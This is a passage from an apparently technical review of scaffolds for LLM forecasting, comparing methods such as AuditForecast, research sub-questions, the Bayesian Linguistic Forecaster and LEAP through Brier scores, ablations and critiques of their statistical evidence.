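The model must return its forecast in a fixed format, with one field for the method and inputs behind *p*₀, one for *p*₀ itself, and one for the final calculation. Each factor has its own fields for the evidence, the reason *p*₀ doesn't already account for it, the assessment and the multiplier.

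This is stricter than a prompt alone but looser than a program that controls each step. A single agent carries out every stage, in an order set by the prompt. The format guarantees that the report includes a *p*₀, but not that the model chose it before the final number.

### Two worked reports

One question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The model found an overnight price of $296.71 and used recent price swings and option prices to estimate that the stock typically moves 1.53% in a day. The stock had to rise 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations, which has a 23.6% chance under a bell curve with no drift.

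The model then adjusted the odds for three factors. Stock index futures were down overnight (×0.85). Apple had traded above $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once (×0.78). The company had reported strong earnings and a share buyback in April (×1.12). The odds fell from 0.308 to 0.229, for a final forecast of 19%. Apple closed below $300. Three "deep research" agents, which browse at length and write long reports, had answered 75%, 45% and 43%.

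The scope check probably failed here. The model retrieved the futures at 12:07 a.m. and Apple's price at 1:08 a.m., when the stock was already below its previous close of $297.84. By then the price most likely reflected the weak futures, so the 0.85 factor counts the same news twice. The price surely reflected the earnings from April too. The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the forecast would still be 19% with both factors removed.

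In a baseball question, the hard part was setting *p*₀. The model had to estimate the chance that the Seattle Mariners (11 wins, 15 losses) would beat the St. Louis Cardinals (14 wins, 10 losses) away from home. It used log5, a formula that converts two teams' win rates into the chance that one beats the other. The raw records give Seattle 34%, but the season had only just begun, so the model first pulled both records towards 50% and got 47%. Multipliers of 0.90 for Seattle's poor away record and 1.60 for its better starting pitcher then raised the forecast to 56%. Applied to 34%, the same multipliers give 43%. Seattle won, but the choice of favourite depended on how strongly the model adjusted the records, which it never stated.

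### Scores on live questions

In April and May 2026, Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast on open questions that resolved within a week. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from FutureX, a live benchmark for AI agents. The main comparison was Think&Search, in which the same model alternates between searching and reasoning and then gives a probability. The table shows Brier scores for the systems and for the market price at the time of the forecast.

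| Model | Source | Questions | Think&Search | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 562 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 220 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 49 | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 562 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 220 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 49 | 0.122 | 0.121 | – |
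| Gemini-3-Flash | Polymarket | 391 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Kalshi | 251 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | FutureX | 67 | 0.167 | 0.132 | – |

AuditForecast did better than Think&Search in all nine comparisons, and its scores on the two markets were 8–24% lower (lower is better). No prompt in Schoenegger's studies had as large an effect, and the consistency across three models is encouraging.

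But there is less evidence than the number of questions suggests. The overall scores imply that about three-quarters of the GPT models' Polymarket questions were about stocks, which tend to rise and fall together. On 22 April, news of a ceasefire with Iran lifted the whole market, so many forecasts were right or wrong for the same reason. The evidence for GPT-5.4's gain on FutureX is weaker still. The scores imply that more than half of that gain came from the five questions, out of 49, in the benchmark's easiest level. Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these scores.

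Beating the market price on Polymarket is also less impressive than it sounds, since Think&Search did so with all three models. Options traders may price Apple's volatility more carefully than Polymarket traders price a short bet on it. On Kalshi, only GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast clearly beat the market.

The gains were small where no good formula exists. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.254 with Think&Search and 0.252 with AuditForecast, both slightly worse than always answering 50%. Because the two markets' questions were about stocks, crypto, finance, entertainment and sports, the results are weak evidence about questions on treaties or prime ministers, where a forecaster has to choose a comparison class instead of a formula.

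### Base rate, arithmetic or extra work

Extra work doesn't explain AuditForecast's greater accuracy. At medium and high reasoning settings, it searched the web substantially less than Think&Search on 90 Polymarket questions and was still more accurate. On another 142 questions, it was more accurate than three deep-research agents and had the lowest cost per question. The fairest comparison is with the agent that also used GPT-5.4, since the other two ran on OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini. Some of the gain over Think&Search may come from AuditForecast's ability to do calculations by running code, since Cao and colleagues describe Think&Search only as a loop of searching and reasoning.

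The starting probability seems to supply most of the gain. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, *p*₀ alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this by about 0.004, to 0.094. Two time-series forecasting models, each given a year of past data, scored about 0.124. On all of GPT-5.4's Polymarket questions, the total gain over Think&Search was 0.012. This suggests that the factors account for about a third of the improvement and the better starting probability for the rest, though the split is rough because the two gains were measured on different sets of questions.

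Another experiment points the same way. Cao and colleagues built a "free-form" scaffold that had the model list its evidence, weight each item and combine the weights however it liked. The model almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted points. On 149 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.124 with this scaffold and 0.115 with AuditForecast on Polymarket, and 0.160 and 0.146 respectively on Kalshi. The gaps were similar for the smaller GPT model. Both scaffolds produced structured output with visible arithmetic, and the most obvious difference was that AuditForecast started from a probability with a justification.

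The evidence for the odds arithmetic is much thinner. Cao and colleagues ran ablations with GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| *p*₀ alone, no factors | 0.0802 |
| Factors added or subtracted as percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Model combines *p*₀ and the factors by judgment | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

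Thirty-seven events are too few to establish the pattern in the table, where the factors improve accuracy only when the model checks them and multiplies them in odds, and stopping at *p*₀ is more accurate otherwise. If one version gives 10% and another 45% on a single event that doesn't happen, that alone creates a gap of 0.005 between them, about the size of every difference in the table.

Results from related systems conflict. *LEAP* (2026) reports better forecasts when a program combines a prior with likelihoods that the model estimates for each piece of evidence. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found explicit Bayesian updating less accurate than letting the model revise its own forecast.

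The evidence for the independence check is somewhat better, because its mechanism is visible. On the 43% of events where the model merged overlapping factors, it kept 1.1 factors on average with the check and 2.6 without it. Removing the check also increased the average shift away from *p*₀ from 0.15 to 0.24 in log-odds and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104. Both shifts are modest. A shift of 0.15 would move a forecast of 20% to about 23%, so the final answer is mostly *p*₀.

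### What the audit found

Because every report has the same fields, Cao and colleagues were able to look for errors separately in each part of GPT-5.4's stock price forecasts.

The model calculated the base probability with the same kind of formula as in the Apple example 92% of the time, but its runs used different estimates of volatility. Some took it from option prices, some from recent price movements, and some from a blend. All three choices scored better than the market price, though not equally well. Using the formula reduced the problem of choosing a comparison class to choosing one number, which is progress, but only for questions where everybody agrees on the formula.

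After each question had resolved, a second language model searched the web, reconstructed what had happened, and graded the factors in the original reasoning. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% had a reasonable size. Overstated factors were much more common than understated ones. The original model also missed about a quarter of the relevant factors it could have found at the time. Sometimes it found the news but didn't use it. For example, only about half of the stock forecasts for 22 April included the Iran ceasefire as a factor, although the search summaries often mentioned it. The model also tended to miss patterns spread over several sources, such as a whole sector moving together.

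These percentages are somewhat suspect because the grader knew how the price had moved before it judged the reasoning. Also, a multiplier of 0.85 shifts the estimate only slightly toward No, and one closing price can't show whether that shift was right.

### Do models beat a constant forecast?

A base rate is also a benchmark. If 32% of a set of questions resolve Yes, answering 32% every time gives a Brier score of 0.218. A model that doesn't beat that score has gained no accuracy from reading the questions.

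*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) ran this comparison on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Six models received only the text of each question, with no news or search. The constant forecast was the actual share of Yes outcomes in the same period, and its score of about 0.216 implies a share of roughly 32%. The results below are for questions that resolved after June 2025.

| Model | Questions | Brier score | Constant forecast |
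|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 |

The four Claude models beat a constant forecast of 32% by 11–15%. This improvement is statistically significant but small, given that the constant uses no information from the question. The larger Qwen model was indistinguishable from the constant, and the smaller one, Qwen 7B, was significantly worse.

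The constant had a small advantage because it used the exact share of Yes outcomes, which nobody knows in advance. The share before 2025 was about 37%, and using that figure instead would have worsened the constant's score by only about 0.003. Some of the newer models may also have benefited from outcomes in their training data. Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, after about 480 of its questions had resolved. This can't explain the whole result, though, because Opus 4.1 had the best score and its training data stops in March 2025.

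Li and colleagues also split the Claude Opus score into parts. The model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones improved the score by 0.034 compared with the constant, but poor calibration (stated probabilities that don't match how often events happen) reduced that gain by 0.012. Adjusting the model's probabilities could recover some of that loss, but separating likely from unlikely events better would take more knowledge of each case.

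Results elsewhere vary with the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions, and only one beat the base rate. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), three of four models beat the base rate when predicting whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, scoring 0.101–0.130 against 0.193, although the models may have remembered some of the outcomes. Newer models still lack information when they can't search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 5.5 with Polymarket prices on 54 questions, and without search they all scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the Brier Index.

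## Breaking a question into smaller questions

A base rate reflects how similar past cases turned out, but a forecaster also needs the details of the current case. Many developers try to account for these details through decomposition, which can mean two quite different procedures.

To forecast whether two countries will sign a trade treaty this year, a model can list the steps that must all happen: the leaders meet, negotiators settle the text, both cabinets approve it, and the leaders sign before the deadline. It then gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Alternatively, the model can write sub-questions to guide its research, such as whether either government faces an election this summer, look into each one, and then forecast the treaty as a whole. In this second method, the answers to the sub-questions inform the forecast, but no formula combines them into the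 final number.

The evidence weakly favours research sub-questions. They improved accuracy by about 6% in the main experiment, but extra research alone might explain the gain. Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is mathematically sound but easy to do badly.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose each of the treaty's four steps has a true chance of 0.9 once the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.9⁴ = 0.66. A model that underestimates each step at 0.8 gets 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so a 10-point error on each step becomes a 25-point error on the treaty. That adds 0.246² = 0.061 to the expected Brier score, more than twice the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in ForecastBench's first round. With ten such steps, the true chance would be 35% and the model's estimate would be 11%.

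The errors compound because they are all in the same direction. If the model put two steps at 0.8 and the other two at 1.0, the product would be 0.64, which is almost right. But forecasters' errors do tend to be in the same direction. Many people are reluctant to put more than 80% or 90% on anything, so the more steps they list, the lower their answer, whatever the question.

Multiplying also requires the right probabilities. For three steps the rule is:

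P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The forecaster has to judge each later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his overall chance at 2%. Giving each stage a 50% chance produces about that number (0.5⁶ = 1.6%). Trump won the nomination. The Alignment Forum's page on the *multiple stage fallacy* argues that a low forecast may have been reasonable in advance. But if Trump passed the first four stages, a forecaster should have concluded that he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed. The more likely mistake was to assume that he would still have at best a 50% chance at each of the other two. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that lists this mistake as the first and most important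 problem with such forecasts.

The size of the error depends on how closely the steps are linked. Suppose each of the four treaty steps has an 80% chance when considered separately. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 41%. If they all depend on whether the two governments want a deal, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to 80%. If at most one step can fail, the chance is only 20%. Knowing only the four separate chances, a forecaster can place the combined chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. *ParlayMarket* (2026) describes the same problem in betting contracts that pay out only if several events all happen. A market maker who multiplies the separate prices sells the combined contract too cheaply when the events tend to happen together, and an informed trader can keep buying it.

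Language models seem to handle combined events worse than single ones. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's probabilities contradict each other as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Adding questions about combinations of stocks, or about several days together, increased this profit. Part of the increase may come from asking more questions, which creates more chances for contradictions.

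A list of steps also describes only one route to the outcome. The foreign ministers might sign the treaty without the leaders ever meeting. If the four steps have a 66% chance and other routes would produce a treaty in 30% of the remaining cases, the probability of a treaty is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.76. A model that multiplies four estimates of 0.8 and leaves out the other routes forecasts 41%. All three mistakes usually push the forecast down. Since most forecasting questions resolve No, a scaffold that makes forecasts too low could still get a decent average score while doing very badly on the events that happen.

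People can forecast more accurately when they answer smaller questions and a formula combines their answers. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants estimated directly what opponents would do and also answered smaller questions. Researchers then combined the answers using four formulas. Three of the formulas were more accurate than the direct estimates, partly because they reduced the spread of forecasts from people who knew little about the topic. This is only loosely relevant to a language model that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps. The closest test on models is of an event-decomposition prompt from Schoenegger and colleagues, which did slightly but not significantly worse than a plain prompt.

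### Sub-questions as a research plan

The best experiment on research sub-questions comes from the company FutureSearch. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025. Typical examples are whether the FDA would approve a certain eye drug by the end of the year and whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine. The team then forecast 500 randomly chosen questions twice each.

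For the baseline, GPT-5 searched the web and summarised what it found, and Gemini 3 Pro read the summary and gave a probability. For the other version, an agent first wrote three to five sub-questions, which were meant to differ from each other, have uncertain answers and make sense to someone who had never seen the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast each one separately. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using the original summary and all the new material, with advice not to rely too much on the sub-forecasts.

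| | Without sub-questions | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.122–0.161 | 0.115–0.149 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Separation of likely from unlikely events (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Using sub-questions improved the Brier score by 6%. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold even on a one-sided test.

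The last two rows of the table are more surprising. With sub-questions, Gemini became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the whole gain came from better calibration. If sub-questions had uncovered useful facts about each case, Gemini should have become better at telling these events apart. These components are noisy with 500 questions, so the small decline may be chance. As with the base-rate prompt, lowering every forecast might have achieved much of the gain. On the full question set, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened. Subtracting eight points from every forecast would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.006, two-thirds of the gain from sub-questions.

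Extra research alone could also explain the result. The version with sub-questions had several more rounds of searching, and Bosse and colleagues did not test a version that spent the same effort on the main question. That is understandable, since the experiment was meant to show that the questions reward more effort. Most of the sub-question research also took place two days after the main research, so it could include more recent news, though this probably had little effect on questions that ran until the end of December.

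A later study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), includes a control for extra effort. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions. These were variations on the original question rather than steps towards an outcome, and included its opposite, alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions, such as whether a candidate will win by 1% or by 5%. GPT-5.1 searched for news and forecast all of them. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, then read the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the answers.

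This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Combining ten independent forecasts of the original question, without any related questions, improved it by 6.6%, about the same as the FutureSearch gain. Extra computation alone can therefore plausibly produce an improvement of that size, though the questions and models were different.

The results also suggest that the reasoning matters more than the probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the probabilities, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Adjusting the probabilities mathematically to remove contradictions gave a 2.8% improvement. So related questions seem to help mainly because a model looks up and thinks through more material, which is also the purpose of research sub-questions. The training also mattered, since a language model without it made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

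### Choosing useful sub-questions

Research sub-questions can only help if they ask about things that matter to the main question. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' sub-questions do this, using 293 Polymarket questions. Each of eight models read up to ten news articles and wrote one sub-question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. The researchers then measured how much the main question's market price moved from the day before the sub-question's answer came out to the day after.

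The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far a probability has moved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, because nobody can foresee every surprise.

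Small differences in wording had large effects on how sub-questions scored. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's sub-question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on 25 October and the market moved sharply, so Claude's sub-question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits.

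To measure how much good sub-questions can help, Dai and colleagues also gave other models the true answers to the sub-questions in advance. With Claude's sub-questions, this improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster can only estimate those answers, so the gain in practice should be smaller.

### Can a model name its own cruxes?

A crux is a smaller question whose answer could change the forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the cruxes of their own forecasts. It uses about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus questions and nine for each of 59 games in March Madness, the US college basketball tournament, all collected before the outcomes were known.

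For each question, a model first listed the cruxes it expected, without seeing any of the forecasts. The researchers then had a model compare the forecasts in pairs and list the facts on which they disagreed. For example, the forecasts of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt differed in how heavily they weighted the recent bankruptcy of its rival Spirit. The model's advance list had included the more general question of whether Frontier would keep enough cash.

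Reber and colleagues compared the lists by taking up to 25 cruxes from each and grouping those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. This share depends heavily on how many cruxes are alone in their group, so they also calculated it after randomly shuffling which list each crux came from. If the advance list resembled the real one, the two figures would be about equal. They also extracted cruxes from one finished forecast and compared them with cruxes from pairs that did not include it.

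| Questions | Source of the cruxes | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | One finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | One finished forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance mostly differed from the ones their forecasts disagreed on. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast matched much better. The Metaculus test was somewhat unfair because the model naming cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. But the gap remained in the basketball test, where that model read the same scouting reports as the forecasters. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third. Three other models showed a gap in the same direction, but its size is uncertain because generating the Metaculus crux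 lists again changed it by about ten points.

The study can't show whether decomposition finds cruxes better than other methods. One of the eleven Metaculus prompts told the model to split the question into four to eight sub-questions and pick the ones forecasters would disagree on. Others asked for a debate, a premortem or step-by-step reasoning. Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to all eleven and did not report separate results for each prompt.

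They also measured disagreement between forecasts, which is different from accuracy. A crux counts equally whether it would move the forecast by one point or by forty. A fact that every forecast gets wrong in the same way never appears as a crux, so a sub-question that no two forecasts disagree about could still be worth researching.

Even so, the result is a reason to doubt scaffolds that write all their sub-questions at the start. A developer could instead run several quick forecasts, find where they disagree and research those points before making the final forecast. Reber and colleagues did not test whether this would improve accuracy. Comparing all the basketball forecasts for one game cost an estimated six to eight cents, on top of the cost of making them.

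## Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

Even with a starting probability and some research, a language model using a scaffold still has to work out how far each finding should move the forecast. Bayes's rule gives the exact answer to a forecaster who knows how many times more likely the finding is if the event will happen than if it won't, but a language model has to guess that number.

Developers have tried two designs. In one, the model keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after every search. In the other, the model only rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports each outcome, and a program computes the forecast from those ratings.

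### A belief that the model rewrites after every search

The best-documented system of the first kind is the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), from April 2026. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model reads the question and everything found so far, then returns an action and a belief state in a single response. The action can be a web search, a request for a cheaper model to summarise some pages, a call for a data series such as a stock's price history, or the final forecast. The belief state is a short record of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model must also explain why its probability changed. The code then carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

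This loop uses its record as a notepad and doesn't apply Bayes's rule. Murphy writes that the system is "not actually doing Bayesian inference in any technical sense", because the model never outputs an estimate of how likely the evidence is under either outcome.

One test question asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. BLF runs five times on each question, and one of the runs went like this:

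| Step | What the model found | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 50% |
| 1 | Attempts to rename places usually fail | 5% |
| 2 | Trump had signed the order, and Google Maps had changed its label | 65% |
| 3–8 | Several searches, nothing decisive | 65% |
| 9 | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which sites are slow to replace | 28% |

WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. The jump from 5% to 65% multiplied the odds by 35. That is a large update for an order that had been public for months, and it mostly corrected a first estimate that had ignored the order. The model then stayed at 65% through six inconclusive steps, although repeatedly finding no sign of a change is weak evidence against one. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images, and the five forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

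### BLF against crowds and historical frequencies

Murphy backtested BLF on 400 ForecastBench cases from two rounds in October and November 2025. Half were market questions and half dataset questions, and together they produced 791 outcomes because most dataset questions resolve on several dates. The baseline, which used no language model, copied the market price or community forecast on market questions. On dataset questions it gave the historical frequency for that type of question, such as 0% for a tenfold spike in conflict events and 99% for a swimming record still standing. BLF received the same figures as starting estimates.

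The paper exists in two versions with somewhat different results. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| System | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF, April version | 85.2 | 62.4 | 73.8 |
| BLF, later revision | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi AI's system | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Crowd forecasts and historical frequencies | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

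In the April version, BLF beat the crowd on market questions by a statistically significant 3.7 points. In the revision, the lead is 2.3 points (a Brier score of 0.026 against the crowd's 0.034) and is no longer significant, so it is unclear whether BLF's forecasts contain any information that the market's don't.

BLF's lead on dataset questions is significant in both versions, but part of it does not come from updating. A fifth of those questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date. BLF answers these without the language model, using a formula that counts how often the temperature at that time of year exceeded the threshold in the past. The formula scored 59.1, compared with 50 for always answering 50%. If the baseline scored no higher than 50 on these questions, the formula alone would account for nearly half of BLF's lead on dataset questions.

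BLF's difficulty-adjusted score was 71.0, and the median for ForecastBench's superforecasters is 70.9, but the superforecasters answered different questions in a different period. Murphy later ran the system on 23,150 outcomes from 14 rounds, and its unadjusted score was about three points lower than in the two rounds of the main test.

### What each part of BLF adds

For the ablations in the April version, Murphy removed the market prices, historical frequencies and recalibration. This base system scored 77.1 on market questions, 61.8 on dataset questions and 69.4 overall. The table shows how many points each change added or subtracted. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

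| Change to the system | Market | Dataset | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search and no data tools | −9.2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7* | −4.6 |
| Five searches at once instead of step by step | +1.7* | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No belief state | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Weaker model (Kimi) | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Weaker model (Gemini 3 Flash) | −3.8 | −0.8* | −2.3 |
| No data tools | +2.0 | −2.8 | −0.4* |
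| Less thinking per step | +0.4* | −0.1* | +0.2* |
| Market price added | +7.1 | +0.2* | +3.7 |
| Market price added and no date limit on searches | +14.0 | +5.1 | +9.5 |

In a separate analysis, using one run instead of five cost 1.2 points. Recalibrating the full system's probabilities made no significant difference.

Removing the belief state from BLF reduced accuracy as much as replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Kimi, but losing the running summary may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison also changed two other things. The prompt for the version with a belief state tells the model to form a base rate before searching, and the prompt for the other version omits that step. The loss on market questions is 0.012 in Brier score, about the same as the 0.011 that Schoenegger and colleagues measured for a base-rate instruction alone. A run without a belief state is also scored as a 50%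 forecast if it reaches the step limit, whereas BLF uses its latest probability.

The result on dataset questions is doubtful for another reason. The April paper's table on averaging gives a score of 58.6 on these questions, not 61.8, for what appears to be the same base system. The version without a belief state scored 58.2, so if 58.6 is correct, the belief state would add only 0.4 points.

The evidence that searching step by step helps is weaker still. On market questions, which depend most on judgment, running five searches at once and then reasoning did slightly better than revising after each search. This batch version did worse overall only because of dataset questions, where its score fell to 51.9, barely better than answering 50% every time. That suggests it failed to use the data series.

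None of these tests corrects for the number of comparisons, and all of them treat the 791 outcomes as independent, although a single stock question can supply three. The smaller differences may therefore be less certain than their significance levels imply.

### The leakage audit

The last row of the ablation table shows why leakage matters for BLF. When both versions had the market price, removing the date limit on searches raised the market score by another 6.9 points. That is three times BLF's lead over the crowd in the revised paper.

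Murphy used four defences against leaks of later information. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each result and dropped any that described later events. The data tools returned no data from after the forecast date, and the code blocked sites that might display the outcome. Afterwards another model, Grok 4.1, checked 2,272 search results from the October round for leaks the defences had missed.

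Grok flagged 341 results as leaks, but the filter had already dropped 320 of them. The other 21 made up 1.5% of the 1,375 results that reached the forecasting model. Of the 76 questions that used web search, 14 (18%) had at least one flagged result.

Some of those flags are mistakes. For example, Grok flagged a page about conflict in Ethiopia because it linked to a later report, although the page itself contained no later news. The filter mistakenly dropped 577 (30%) of the results that Grok classified as clean, which made the backtest slightly harder than live forecasting.

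For a pessimistic estimate of the effect of leakage, suppose all 14 questions were among the round's 100 market questions, and each leak removed an error equal to the crowd baseline's average (0.034). Leakage would then improve BLF's market Brier score by 0.005, more than half of its 0.008 lead over the crowd. The true effect is probably much smaller, since a page can mention a later date without revealing the answer. But a 1.5% leak rate alone doesn't rule out that leakage explains much of BLF's lead on market questions.

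### A version closer to Bayes's rule

The revised paper also tests whether more explicit updating would help. Murphy replayed the evidence that BLF had collected and asked a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each item would be if the answer turned out to be Yes, and how typical it would be if the answer were No. A program turned the two scores into an update. In some variants the model also saw the earlier evidence and was told to judge only what the new item added.

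These variants were less accurate than letting the model revise its own probability. This result seemed to conflict with LEAP's in the discussion of AuditForecast, the scaffold that multiplies odds for each factor. Murphy calls the result preliminary, and it applies only to the ways of asking the experiment tried.

The typicality scale may be part of the problem. Suppose a minister's odd remark has a 2% chance of occurring if a treaty is coming and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. The remark should multiply the odds of a treaty by 20. But it is untypical in both cases, so a model could reasonably score it 0 or 1 both times and update far too little.

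### Folding the history into a summary

BLF's model can always reread its full search history, so the belief state only supplements that history. A later system, described in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), gives the model a "fold" tool that it can call whenever it finishes a line of research. The model writes down its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, what it has searched for and what remains to be done. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and this summary.

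The researchers also trained a model to use the tool. They started with Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on examples of research with folding. They then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, using two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Another model set the reward by grading each stretch of research on its searches, treatment of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping, but not on whether the forecasts came true. It gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts.

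The table separates the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the training. Polymarket-Sim is a set of 126 Polymarket questions from one week, and the ForecastBench column covers 229 questions. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Version of Qwen3.6 | Polymarket-Sim | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no folding | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with folding | 0.193 | – |
| Fine-tuned, with folding | 0.162 | 0.192 |
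| Fine-tuned and PPO, with folding | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Fine-tuned and GRPO, with folding | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| PPO only, no folding | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| GRPO only, no folding | 0.162 | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

On Polymarket-Sim, the best version improved on the original model by 0.074. Folding alone accounts for 0.028 (38%) of that improvement, and training accounts for the rest. The scaffold's gain on ForecastBench is unknown because the team missed a submission for the untrained model with folding.

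A gain of 0.028 from a scaffold is large, but it comes from one week of questions and one model, and Chai and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it. The untrained model gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 90 of the 126 questions with folding and on 88 without it, so much of the gain probably came from changes in how confident the forecasts were.

After training, the benefit of folding depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, the folding version scored much better (0.147 against 0.238), while with GRPO the two versions scored almost the same (0.160 against 0.162). Only the folding models were fine-tuned first, so these differences may not come from folding alone. The best model also beat much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.153), but those ran without folding, so that result doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect either.

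Chai and colleagues report another finding that is in tension with their method. They checked 150 research runs on 30 questions by hand and found that runs with flaws, such as unsupported jumps in probability, picked the right outcome about as often as runs without such flaws. They conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning, but these flaws may instead have little effect on accuracy.

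### Judging each item separately

*LEAP*, from September 2026, describes the second design. LEAP doesn't do any research. It takes a fixed set of evidence that another agent has collected and turns it into a forecast in three stages:

1. **Prior.** If the target has a reliable history, such as a share price, a program computes the prior from it. Otherwise a model that can't see the evidence supplies one from general knowledge. If no reasonable base rate exists, every option starts equal.
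2. **Likelihoods.** A model reads one item of evidence at a time, without seeing the others or any running forecast. It says whether the item supports or opposes each option, and a fixed table turns those labels into numbers.
3. **Combination.** A program combines the prior with all the likelihoods. No model touches the result.

For questions where several options can be true, the rule for each option is

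log posterior odds = log prior odds + *η* × Σ *wᵢℓᵢ*

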